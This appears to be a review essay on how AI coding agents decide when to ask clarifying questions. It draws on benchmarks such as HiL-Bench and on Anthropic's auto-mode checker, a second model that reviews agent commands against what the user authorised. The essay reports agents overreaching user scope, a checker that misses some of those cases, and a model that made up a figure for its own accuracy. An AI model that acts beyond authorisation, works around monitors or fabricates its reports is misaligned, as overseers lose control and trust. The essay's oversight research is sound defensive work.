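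In *Episode-Calibrated Action Prefixes from Robot-Object Graph Forecasts* (2026), an uncertain robot commits to fewer of its planned steps, or to none, instead of asking. This would suit an agent whose principal is asleep, provided the agent can safely stop after the steps it takes.

### Giving the agent a way to ask

Changing the harness can also change how often a model asks. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness presents asking as a separate action, like running a command. They didn't test this by adding a question tool to OpenCode, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a much smaller gap between two harnesses. They still recommend a standard question tool, along with a check that stops an agent from finishing with an empty message or a vague trial run.

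An agent with a tool for asking questions may still lack the judgement to use it well. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, hid three to five necessary details in each of 300 software and database tasks, and gave agents a tool that supplied any detail they asked about. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the four models, solved 90.7% of database tasks when it had all the information and 39.3% when it had to ask for some of it. On software tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%.

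The scoring is harsh because missing a single detail fails the task. An agent with an 80% chance of finding each of four details would find all four only 41% of the time. But Opus found 34.6% of the details in the software tasks, so the scoring isn't the main reason it did badly.

### Look first, then ask

An agent that puts all its questions in one message at the start interrupts its principal once, but it can ask only about gaps it can see in the instruction. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the text of the database tasks but no access to the databases, the share of missing details it found fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements are often in the text.

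An agent does better to look around first without changing anything, for instance by listing the files on the disk, and then ask. It will still have to return to its principal if it finds something later.

An agent that asks several questions at once should keep them separate. Pu and colleagues had a language model check agents' questions for faults, and it found poor wording or structure in 97% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included questions. The most common fault across models was running several questions together, which makes it easy for a busy person to answer one and miss the rest.

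### Recording scope

A harness can also check each action against what the user has authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that reviews risky commands before they run. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a command. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the second model should block the command.

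In Anthropic's tests, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. It might take "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. A written scope such as "you may edit these files but not rewrite the history" would leave the checker less to infer.

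The system is most lenient about steps that are easy to undo. An agent can read files and edit those in its project without any check, because the user can review the edits later. When the system blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and brings in the user, so some escalations happen even if the model never asks.

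### How much people will read

Anthropic built this checker because asking users about everything had stopped working. In March 2026, the company described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading, because a careful reviewer would also approve 93 commands in 100 if 93 were fine. Anthropic got better evidence by planting dangerous commands. Testers caught only 13.6% of them, while the automated check blocked 89%. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk. But ordinary users were also avoiding the prompts, and began a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

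Every method in this section ends with a person reading something, so each is limited by how carefully people read. If 97 prompts in 100 are harmless, someone who approves them all unread will be right 97% of the time and has little reason to start reading. Developers should leave routine permissions to an automated check and save users' attention for questions only they can answer.

### Form or judgement?

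Training may teach an agent to produce questions without teaching it when one is needed. "Act or Escalate?" offers some evidence of this, because its model learned to apply a threshold but made up a figure for its own accuracy when nobody supplied one.

In another example from Huang, Zhang and colleagues, a request falsely states that English adjectives go in order of word length, then asks whether "awful huge iron walking sock" or "huge awful iron walking sock" is correct. Two agents trained by rival methods asked for clarification but didn't question the false rule, then followed it to the wrong answer. CLEAT's agent challenged the rule and answered correctly. The researchers selected this case, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

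Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a reward that combines the share of gaps it finds with the share of its questions that are relevant. This reward discourages asking about everything, since an agent that found 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions would score only 14.5%. They report that the model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and that the gains carried over between software and database work. If training had taught only the form of asking, the gains should have largely disappeared on unfamiliar work. They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone.

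CLEAT's gains also carried over to two tests outside its training. On one, a game of twenty questions, the score rose from 49.1% to 57.7%. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 54.9%, so about two thirds of that improvement didn't depend on CLEAT's way of valuing questions.

These results make it unlikely that the agents learned only a particular wording. They are weaker evidence that the agents learned to judge when to ask, because every task in HiL-Bench has gaps to ask about and twenty questions is a game of asking. An agent could improve on both just by asking more questions and wording them slightly better. IN3 does include clear requests, where asking is a mistake, but CLEAT trained on requests of that kind. This objection will stand until someone tests a trained agent on a new kind of work where many instructions need no question.
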